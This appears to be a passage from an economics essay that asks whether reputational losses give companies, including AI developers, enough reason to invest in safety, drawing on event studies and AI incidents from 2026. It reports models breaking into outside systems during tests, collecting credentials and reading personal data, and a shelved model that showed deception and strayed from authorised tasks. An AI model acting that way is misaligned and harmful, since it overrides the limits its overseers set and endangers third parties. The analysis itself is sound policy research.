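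3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return over the two or three days around the news. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Multiply the abnormal return by the company's market value just before the news.
5. Average the results for many companies and test whether chance could explain them.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million, its β is 1.2 and its α is negligible. Over the days around the news, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 5%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that, so the news cost shareholders the other 3.8%, or $38 million.

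Part of the $38 million is money that the company will have to pay out, so the researcher subtracts it:

reputational penalty = total loss − fines and damages − repair costs.

With $10 million in fines and damages and $8 million in repairs, the reputational penalty is $20 million.

The reputational penalty is what remains after the subtraction, so errors in the other figures carry over into it. For example, investors react to the fine they expect, but researchers usually subtract the fine the company eventually paid. If investors expected a $25 million fine and the company paid $10 million, the calculation overstates the reputational penalty by $15 million. The calculation can also mistake the loss of profits from the misconduct itself for reputational damage. A bank that has to stop selling a worthless insurance policy loses the income from it even if no customer leaves.

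### Harm to customers and investors

Accounting fraud needs one more subtraction, because false accounts had made the shares too expensive in the first place. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, made this adjustment for all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion that would be $380 million, which the average breakdown divides as follows:

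| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fall to what they would have been worth with honest accounts | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Expected fines and legal settlements | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times the legal one. It was larger for companies that depended more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

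This is some of the best evidence for the reputation reply, but accounting fraud is a favourable case for it. The main victims are investors, who also set the share price, and a lender who can't trust a company's accounts has an immediate reason to charge it more. The split also depends on an estimate of what the shares would have been worth with honest accounts. If the fraud had inflated the share price by more than estimated, some of the loss attributed to reputation was actually a correction of the inflated price.

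Studies of other frauds support the same conclusion. In earlier work, Karpoff and his colleague John Lott attributed over 90% of companies' losses from committing fraud to lost reputation, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of this research by the asset manager Mirova. The victims in those cases traded with the companies.

In most American studies, news of the misconduct comes out in stages, over years of investigations, charges and lawsuits. Researchers who add up the share price movements at each stage risk including unrelated news and missing leaks. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying British cases. Until about 2011, Britain's financial regulators normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty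 together. Private lawsuits by investors were also almost unknown there, so shareholders did not have to guess what else the company might have to pay.

Armour and colleagues reviewed 341 enforcement cases from 2001 to early 2011 and studied the share prices of the listed companies involved. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines. They also ruled out that these losses came from forgone profits on the forbidden activity alone. When the misconduct had harmed outsiders, for instance by allowing money laundering, the announcement of enforcement had no effect on the share price.

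Product recalls and air crashes resemble AI accidents more closely than fraud does, since companies seldom intend them. In a 1985 study cited by Armour and colleagues, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that makers of recalled drugs and cars lost far more market value than it cost to destroy or repair the products. But three years later, George Hoffer and colleagues corrected problems in the car data and found little sign that the recalls had affected share prices. The evidence of reputational losses is therefore better for drugs than for cars. Minor car recalls are also so common that buyers may learn very little from another one.

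Air crashes are a useful comparison because they kill passengers whether or not the airline was careless. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines' shares fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. They attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to reputation. If customers can tell which accidents are a company's fault, the reputational penalty gives companies a reason to take precautions, and careful companies have less to fear from bad luck. But airline passengers benefit from official crash investigations, and AI users mostly have no equivalent.

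### Harm to strangers

Pollution is the best-studied harm that companies do to people who have no dealings with them. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and found that polluters' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, which left little or nothing to attribute to reputation. According to Mirova, share prices fell by an average of 1.69% on first reports of an allegation and 1.58% on reports of formal charges.

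Investors seem to have cared about how much the company would have to pay. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damages award was $13.2 million and the average cost of compliance and clean-up was $93.6 million. Together these averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares had lost only 0.62%. The 148 include cases that the press first reported when they were settled. Without those, these costs left about a fifth of the fall in share prices that could be attributed to reputation, too little to distinguish from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

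Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the study's results and extended it to more recent cases. Share prices fell by less in the later cases, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. Fines and other legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

Share prices have come to fall less after environmental violations, even as the public has become more concerned about the environment. Flammer (2013) suggested that shareholders' view of companies' environmental behaviour may have shifted considerably over the decades. *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Brady, 2018), a thesis, offers an explanation compatible with that suggestion. Investors who pay more attention to companies' environmental records are less surprised by a new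 violation, so the share price falls less.

If reputation does little to deter polluters, the courts have to do more to deter them. But Wehrly, who co-wrote both environmental studies, notes that judges have sentenced below the recommended range in an unusually high percentage of environmental cases. On this evidence, judges would usually be wrong to assume that a polluter's reputation has already suffered enough.

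Foreign bribery is a similar case. *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) found that companies caught bribing foreign officials suffered negligible reputational losses. The projects they won were so valuable that, on average, the companies at least broke even after paying the penalties. Among the companies in the 143 enforcement actions studied, those also charged with financial fraud suffered large reputational losses and ended up worse off. False accounts harm a company's own investors, whereas bribery mostly harms honest competitors and the public of another country. The official who awarded the contract also wanted the bribe, much as some of Grok's users wanted the pictures.

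Even a disaster may have little lasting effect on a company's value. In January 2019 a dam at a Brazilian mine owned by Vale, the world's largest producer of iron ore, collapsed and killed more than 250 people, many of them mine workers. Vale's New York-listed shares lost 8% that day and 18% the next trading day, but by July they were back in their earlier price range. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues conclude that the disaster did no substantial or structural damage to the company's value.

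That conclusion may be too strong. The price of iron ore had risen by 51% because of a shortage the disaster had caused. Other iron producers would also have gained from this, and Vale's shares may still have been worth less than if the dam had held. A plain chart of the share price includes such influences, which an event study is meant to remove.

Vale's history still weakens the argument that concern for reputation leads companies to prevent disasters. Just over three years earlier, a dam had collapsed at another mine, which Vale owned jointly with the Australian company BHP, and killed 19 people. When Fabio Schvartsman became Vale's chief executive in 2017, he told staff that such a disaster must never happen again. Vale therefore had a second scandal despite the warning from the first and a public commitment to avoid another.

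### The dispute over data breaches

Two studies of cyberattacks appear to conflict. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 attacks on American listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) covered 119 North American companies over the same years, using incidents drawn from news headlines. It found an average loss of 0.89% over three days, but could not rule out that the loss was due to chance.

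The two estimates are closer than they look. A company worth about $70 billion that lost 0.89% of its value would lose $619 million, and many of the companies whose breaches make the news are very large. A few very large companies can also pull the average dollar loss far above the typical one. Celeny and colleagues put the median cost of an incident to an American company at $123 million, a fifth of the three-day average in the other study.

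The main disagreement is over how confident one can be that the loss is real. Celeny and colleagues' result was also highly significant by the usual test, but not after they corrected for two problems that make averages look more precise than they are. Share prices swing more when there is important news, so quiet days understate how much they might move by chance. Similar companies' shares also tend to move together, so 100 companies provide less information than 100 independent observations.

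The second problem alone can change the conclusion. Suppose 100 companies report breaches at about the same time, and each company's abnormal return varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2%. If the returns are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.2%. A fall of 0.89% is more than four times that, which is very unlikely to be chance. But if the returns of each pair of companies have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.66%. The same fall is then only 1.3 times the standard error, which could easily be chance. Correcting for this correlation matters less when the incidents are spread over many years.

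The loss may still be real even though the result is not significant, and the best estimate is 0.89%. Celeny and colleagues found average losses of 1.3% when the incident exposed data and 5.2% when the victim was a health company, but no significant effect from ransomware, which locks a company out of its own systems. This fits the idea that customers react to harm they suffer themselves. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger losses after severe attacks, after a company's first attack and at companies with stronger protection for customers' data. Investors may have been more disappointed in companies they had trusted more. These subgroup results are less certain than the averages, because comparing many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance.

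These figures also include the cost of lawsuits, fines and repairs. A health company may lose more because privacy law is strict, rather than because its patients leave. How others responded to a breach is better evidence of reputational damage. According to research that Celeny and colleagues review, banks lost deposits after a breach, other companies lost sales, and some breached companies' credit ratings fell.

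None of this measures what would happen to an AI developer whose model helped the attackers. In the earlier example of the stolen hospital records, patients would mostly blame the hospital. The hospital would then have a reason to improve its security, but the developer would have hardly any reason to make its model safer.

### How far the pattern holds

The difference in reputational loss between harm to counterparties and harm to strangers could partly reflect the offences themselves. Fraud is deliberate, while a chemical leak may be an accident, and a large clean-up bill leaves less of the loss to attribute to reputation. The British study reduces this problem by comparing cases of financial misconduct under the same regulators, and it finds the same difference. The choice of method is unlikely to explain it, since Karpoff and various co-authors used much the same method for fraud, pollution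 and bribery.

Two well-known car scandals seem not to fit the pattern that share prices fall more when a company harms its customers than when it harms strangers. Volkswagen's shares fell steeply in September 2015 after American regulators announced that its diesel cars had been cheating on emissions tests, though the extra pollution mainly harmed strangers. Investors at first reacted much less to the faulty ignition switches in General Motors' cars, which killed more than 100 people and which the company had known about for over a decade.

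Volkswagen is easier to explain because it had also deceived its customers, who thought they were buying clean cars, and because investors expected enormous fines. General Motors is an exception, at least in the short run. The switches were mostly in older, discontinued models, so new-car buyers may have felt that the scandal did not concern them. A company that harms its customers may therefore avoid a large penalty if future customers see no danger to themselves.

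Boycotts and employee protests are the most obvious ways people could punish a company for harming strangers. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues accept that boycotts can drive customers away and that a good reputation helps a company recruit. But if investors expect a boycott or a wave of resignations, the share price falls to reflect the expected cost. In the environmental studies that Capelle-Blancard and colleagues review, harmful events reduced share prices by about 2% on average, with a median of 0.6%, and those falls also include expected fines and repairs. Boycotts and protests may therefore cost a few companies a lot, but they cannot cost the typical polluter much unless investors consistently underestimate them.

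This argument is weaker for employees. Most of the companies in these samples did not depend on a few specialists whom rivals were eager to hire. A mining company can usually replace engineers who leave in protest, but an AI developer might lose a research team that it could not rebuild for years. The pollution studies provide little evidence about a company in that position.

Suppose the developer in the worked example is worth 2,500 (in millions of dollars, as before) and would owe 400 in damages after an accident. If its counterparties reacted as counterparties did to accounting fraud, the reputational penalty would be about a quarter of its value, or 633. The developer would then spend 22 on precautions instead of 10, still well below the ideal 90, and the total cost to everyone would fall from 510 to 333. If they reacted as counterparties did to pollution, it would still spend 10.

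Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses in Britain were, on average, nearly nine times the fines, but that the loss was unrelated to the size of the fine. The ratio therefore cannot predict the loss in a particular case. Multiplying the 400 in damages by nine, for example, gives 3,600, which is more than the company is worth. A percentage of market value is a safer starting point, though companies vary in how much of their value depends on trust.

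### What share prices miss

Event studies need a share price, so they leave out private companies, including many start-ups. They are also poor at detecting losses at very large companies. If the shares of a company worth $2 trillion typically move by 1.5% in a day for no obvious reason, its value changes by $30 billion. A scandal that cost the company $5 billion in lost customers would be hard to distinguish from that normal movement, even if it destroyed the product concerned. Armour and colleagues found smaller percentage losses at larger companies. A small percentage can still be a lot of money, but a manager whose pay depends on the share price may hardly notice it.

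The samples also include only misconduct that became public, and often only cases that a newspaper or regulator considered important. Haslem, Hutton and Smith, cited by Armour and colleagues, found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included less serious cases. An estimate based on famous scandals is therefore likely to overstate the reputational losses from ordinary failures.

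Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows for accounting fraud. As a very rough estimate, Karpoff and colleagues divided the number of enforcement actions by the number of companies that had to correct their accounts, and got 40%. If that were the true chance, an expected reputational penalty of about 25% of a company's value if caught would amount to an expected penalty of 10% for managers deciding whether to cheat.

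The fall in a company's share price after an accident can also understate the cost of a bad reputation, because share prices respond only to what investors did not already expect. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if it were known to be careful and 80 if it were known to be careless, and investors think the two equally likely. Its shares trade at 90. When an accident shows that it was careless, they fall by 10, although carelessness has cost its owners 20. The owners lost the other 10 earlier, when investors began to suspect carelessness, so a study of how the share price responded to the accident would miss it.

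Investors may also be wrong. A share price three days after a scandal reflects their forecast of how customers will behave over many years, made before most customers have had to decide whether to leave. Sales, contract renewals and staff departures over the following year show more directly whether people punished the company, but it is harder to tell how much of any change the scandal caused.

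## What safety failures have cost AI companies

Share prices are of limited use in measuring how safety failures affect AI companies, because Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026 and OpenAI has not yet listed. For most failures, the best evidence is the company's revenue, its valuation by investors and what it changed afterwards. None of the best-documented cases shows customers leaving in large numbers over a safety failure, but these companies are growing so fast that a sizeable loss could go unnoticed.

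### Mistakes in public

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. On the day Reuters pointed out the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, a loss of about $100 billion, while the wider market fell by about 1%.

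Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error because investors were worried about Google's search business. Microsoft had introduced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google looked unprepared. The error harmed nobody, and the public could not yet use Bard. People often cite the fall as proof that an AI error can be ruinously expensive, but the shares had passed their earlier price by mid-May. Google responded with more outside testing, but a company whose shares fall because it seems to be behind also has a reason to release its next product sooner.

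The people harmed in the Grok scandal of early 2026 mostly had no connection to the company. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, so governments probably influenced the change more than customers did.

The scandal did not keep investors away for long. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, raised a then-record $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares opened 11% above the offer price. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its valuation of about $1.77 trillion does not isolate the value of Grok's reputation.

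Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI subsidiary is more telling. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, has agreed to pay as much as $120.5 billion for computing power, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027. If a company that sells itself on safety will sign such a contract, other customers short of computing power are unlikely to refuse over Grok's pictures.

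### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. One of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

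Anthropic's cases are the best documented. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A third party ran the test environment, which had internet access by mistake. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. But in its September assessment, it also judged that they had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real.

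The victims were outsiders, so the pollution studies would predict little reputational damage. But Iacobucci expects customers to react when they fear for themselves, and businesses that let Claude, Anthropic's family of models, work on their computers might have that fear.

Anthropic's customers could also react quickly, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Many of them can cut back without waiting for a contract to end. The table combines figures from The Indian Express and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The revenue figures for the first two quarters are derived from the published totals.

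| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Share from the five largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | No figure | 36% |
| April to June | $11.5 billion | 143% | No figure |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | 21% |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter of the disclosures, but lost trust may not be the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to the products: people disliked several Claude models, the newer Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI had also disclosed a break-in, yet it reportedly told investors in the autumn that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Revenue from each of Anthropic's five largest customers also reached a record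 between July and September, and together they spent about twice as much as in the first quarter.

These figures rule out a mass departure but not a smaller loss. If the break-ins had reduced Anthropic's growth by five percentage points, it would have lost nearly $600 million of revenue in a single quarter, and nobody outside the company could have detected the loss.

Customers may have stayed because no alternative was obviously safer. Iacobucci's argument about careless industries implies that when several leading developers have the same accident within weeks, customers learn little about any one of them. A break-in at only one company might have cost that company much more.

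Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, sent it a formal demand for information that covered the safety and security of its products. Anthropic may have acted to keep customers, to satisfy officials or because its staff thought it right, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell these motives apart.

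Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude in a sophisticated attack. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to get into roughly 30 targets in September 2025 and succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, written in response to the announcement, argues that a company admitting to misuse of its product risks its valuation and reputation while silent competitors go unpunished. The worry that this will discourage disclosure is reasonable, but this case does not support it, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Takshashila also asked whether Anthropic's incentives would be different if it were a listed company, which it now is.

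### Release decisions and their motives

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, suggests that companies sometimes find caution worth the cost. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

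These faults would have hurt the customers themselves, since nobody wants to hire an agent that lies about its work. The reputation reply therefore predicts the decision, but conviction or fear of regulators after the Hugging Face break-in would explain it equally well. The decision does not seem to have cost OpenAI much. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and, according to The Paypers, was seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round.

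When the testing firm Artificial Analysis asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra factual questions, the model guessed on 59% of those it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. One of Google's Gemini 4 models guessed on only 4%. Artificial Analysis still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in its overall index.

Buyers may have good reason to overlook the guessing. Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, the same as a model that knows only 40% and guesses on 20% of the rest. Most buyers would prefer the first model unless a wrong answer is far worse for them than no answer. The fault is public, traceable and mainly a problem for users, so customers can weigh it for themselves. A high ranking also does not prove high sales. But the case shows that a developer can keep its standing despite a safety weakness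 if the product is otherwise good.

Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is harder to attribute to customers. It mainly benefits strangers whom criminals might attack, and some customers wanted the hacking skill to test their own defences. China's proposed export controls, concern for the company's reputation and its own convictions are all more likely motives. Moonshot also gave up only about a sixth of the possible improvement, since the previous model had scored 33% on the same test, according to The Next Web. By early December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in a comparison by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, so any commercial cost was too small to keep it from leading.

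In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. In the new policy, Futurism reports, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The same logic applies in the race models, where one company's restraint achieves little. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

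Whichever of them is right, customers did not punish Anthropic for the change, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. The promise had protected the public at large from a danger that customers could not observe. Reputation should give companies the least incentive to prevent that kind of danger.

Anthropic lost the American government as a customer by being cautious. It had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation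 in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Conviction is the most plausible motive here, since giving way would have kept a large customer. The case also complicates the argument about reputation, because customers and partners want different things, and a company can lose business for refusing a dangerous use as well as for permitting one.

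Caution can also cost a company the revenue from customers who break its rules. Anthropic roughly estimates in its accounts that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and it expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. Some of the violations may not be dangerous, because commercial terms also cover matters such as who may resell access. Even so, stricter enforcement would reduce Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter, while much of the benefit would go to people who do no business with the company.

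### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 that devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that long lists are common. Companies write them partly to defend against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders, so listing a risk is weak evidence that managers consider it likely.

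Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic described reliable and secure AI as a collective responsibility in a draft of its prospectus and predicted that "the market will reward it", but also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called safety work resource-intensive and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It did not disclose what it spends on safety, but it had said earlier that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July.

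Anthropic was more definite about the rewards for speed. It told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that "a continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It also acknowledged that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay urging the industry to pace itself. Mowshowitz, who read the full document, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to prefer a company less committed to safety.

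Anthropic expects its brand to suffer from its own safety failures and from those of other companies. It warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, and that rivals may not adopt safeguards like its own. American nuclear plant owners faced the same shared-reputation problem after Three Mile Island, and Anthropic's warning suggests that AI companies have not yet solved it.

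Some of the costs Anthropic described have nothing to do with reputation. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes its warning that dangerous abilities may come to light only after release, which could force it to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". Like Apple's bill for repairing its maps, that expense is a reason to test early. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe, so it accepts, at least in principle, that it could cause more damage than anyone could pay for.

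Anthropic's unusual structure limits how much pressure investors can apply. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. This protects managers whether they want to spend more on safety than the market would reward or less than worried shareholders would like.

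### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it raced to build AI that improves itself, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that would serve its own interests. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced its support the same day in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

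At least 80 people had signed a petition about Anthropic's IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. Tegmark urged potential investors to think twice.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. That evening the company priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million, including the founders' shares, instead of the 825 million it had first planned. The shares closed the next day at $97.17, up 17%. The company's expected value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October, but The Paypers links that decline to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a fall in technology shares, both of which came before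 the statement.

The statement may still have had an effect. The shares had no earlier price to compare with, and investors had placed many of their orders before the statement appeared. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, so a loss of $15 billion would have been only 1%. The price moved far more than that on the first day, closing almost 16% below its high of $115. The evidence shows only that the criticism did not prevent a very successful sale.

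Investors may also have fully believed the statement and still bought shares. An investor who refuses to buy bears the same risk from runaway AI as one who accepts, but gives up the profit. A boycott could work only if enough investors joined to limit Anthropic's funding, and each would rather leave that to the others. Investors thinking only of profit would have considered just how safety failures could affect their returns. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described misbehaving AI agents as a real investment risk that could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or damage to business customers' trust. Of these, only the damage to customers' trust is a reputational penalty.

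Employees may respond more than investors do. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that a researcher left Anthropic in alarm in September 2026 after three years there. Later that month, Wang and Soni wrote that Anthropic had recently pledged to disclose more about how it uses its models to build their successors. Nothing shows that the resignation caused the pledge, but staff can see risks that customers and other outsiders can't. The share sale is expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, which would give them the means to leave but also a stake in the company's success.

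### Statistical studies of AI risk

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives the most alarming estimate. It found that five American banks and financial firms lost an average of 21.04% of their market value, beyond ordinary market movements, in the short period around an AI incident. A loss that size would be enormous, more than half the 38% that companies lose on average from accounting fraud.

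Five firms are far too few for such a figure to be a reliable estimate of the usual loss. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be about 21%. If the losses instead averaged 21% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 58% to a gain of 16%.

Firms with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms, which Durongkadej and colleagues treat as part of the incidents' impact. But a struggling firm may be more likely to deploy AI carelessly, and its shares may fall for other reasons. These were also financial firms, not AI developers, so the result is little evidence of whether the company that built the model gets blamed. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, possibly because firms in the industry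 share a reputation, but the loss could easily have had another cause.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether the shares that moved most with news about AI risk earned different returns later. She used software to sort 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI and risk, published between 2016 and 2025, into recurring topics. She then matched the relevant topics to seven kinds of AI risk in a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each kind with a good enough match, she measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the amount of news.

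Only news in the "misinformation" category had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with this news later earned about 0.5% a month more than those that rose least, or 6% to 7% a year, after adjustment for other known influences. Despite its label, the category peaked mainly on news about AI laws, executive orders and voluntary commitments, so Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear government policy was. Investors apparently demanded a higher return for holding shares that do badly when policy is uncertain.

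Shen could not test whether investors price the risk of AI safety failures, because none of the topics matched that category closely enough to receive any weight. For judging the reputation reply, this gap matters more than the study's main result. Shen did test misuse by malicious people and found no reliable effect.

In this kind of study, a risk is "priced" if investors earn extra for bearing a danger that they cannot avoid by holding many different shares. They can avoid the danger of a scandal at one company this way, so that company's shares might rightly lose half their value after an accident without any such premium appearing in the data. A finding of no premium for misuse, even in a full set of results, therefore does not mean that a company responsible for misuse would escape a reputational penalty.

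Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied what organisations do after an AI failure, which neither of the studies above covers. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, they collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them (71%). Many responses did not fit the existing catalogue of safety measures, so the researchers added four categories: restricting or correcting the system, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for kinds of response missing from the original catalogue.

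Those percentages are based on counts of articles and labels, so a famous incident weighs more than an obscure one, and reporters may have left out what a company did. They also don't show whether customers, courts or the company's own staff prompted the response. Still, avoidance and denial came up often enough to need their own category, which matters because a company that can get through a scandal by avoiding or denying the problem has less reason to fix the product.

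## Choosing a rule that fits the failure

A rule helps only if it corrects the reason a company stopped spending on safety too soon, and if officials can get the information needed to apply it. Liability does little to restrain a founder who thinks an accident is impossible, and warnings to customers offer little protection to people who never bought the product. The table pairs the failures found so far with the remedies most likely to correct them.

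| Failure | Remedy | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot judge safety | Disclosure and outside audits | How to measure safety so that buyers can compare products |
| Strangers suffer harm that investigators can trace | Liability | Who caused the harm and what it cost |
| The company could not pay for the harm | Compulsory insurance | Which harms to cover and up to what amount |
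| A catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders | Safety standards or testing before release | Roughly how likely and how large the harm is, and which precautions reduce it |
| Rivals can copy safety research | Subsidies | Which research is worth paying for |

### Disclosure, audits and investigations

An audit can give a company a reason to be careful without ordering it to do anything. In the worked example (all figures in millions of dollars), a company that faced only 400 in damages spent 10 on precautions. It spent 30 when each percentage-point cut in risk also brought in another 12 in sales. Buyers can reward safety only if somebody tells them how risky the product is. An audit that gave them this information would cut the total cost to everyone from 510 to 280, not counting the audit itself. But it would achieve nothing if buyers didn't care about the people at risk.

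Investigations after an accident also strengthen reputation as an incentive, because customers learn from them whom to blame. If customers have only a 50% chance of finding out, the total cost in the example is 338. An official inquiry that made blame certain would reduce it to 280 without a fine. Inquiries also have a low expected cost, since they are needed only after an accident. At a 2.5% risk of accident, an inquiry costing 100 adds an expected 2.5 to the cost of each release.

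Lawsuits can have the same effect, as Goldberg and Zipursky argued, unless a settlement keeps the findings secret. A company may also run fewer tests if it expects the results to be used against it in court. Courts and regulators can reduce that temptation by treating failure to test as a fault in itself.

### When liability works

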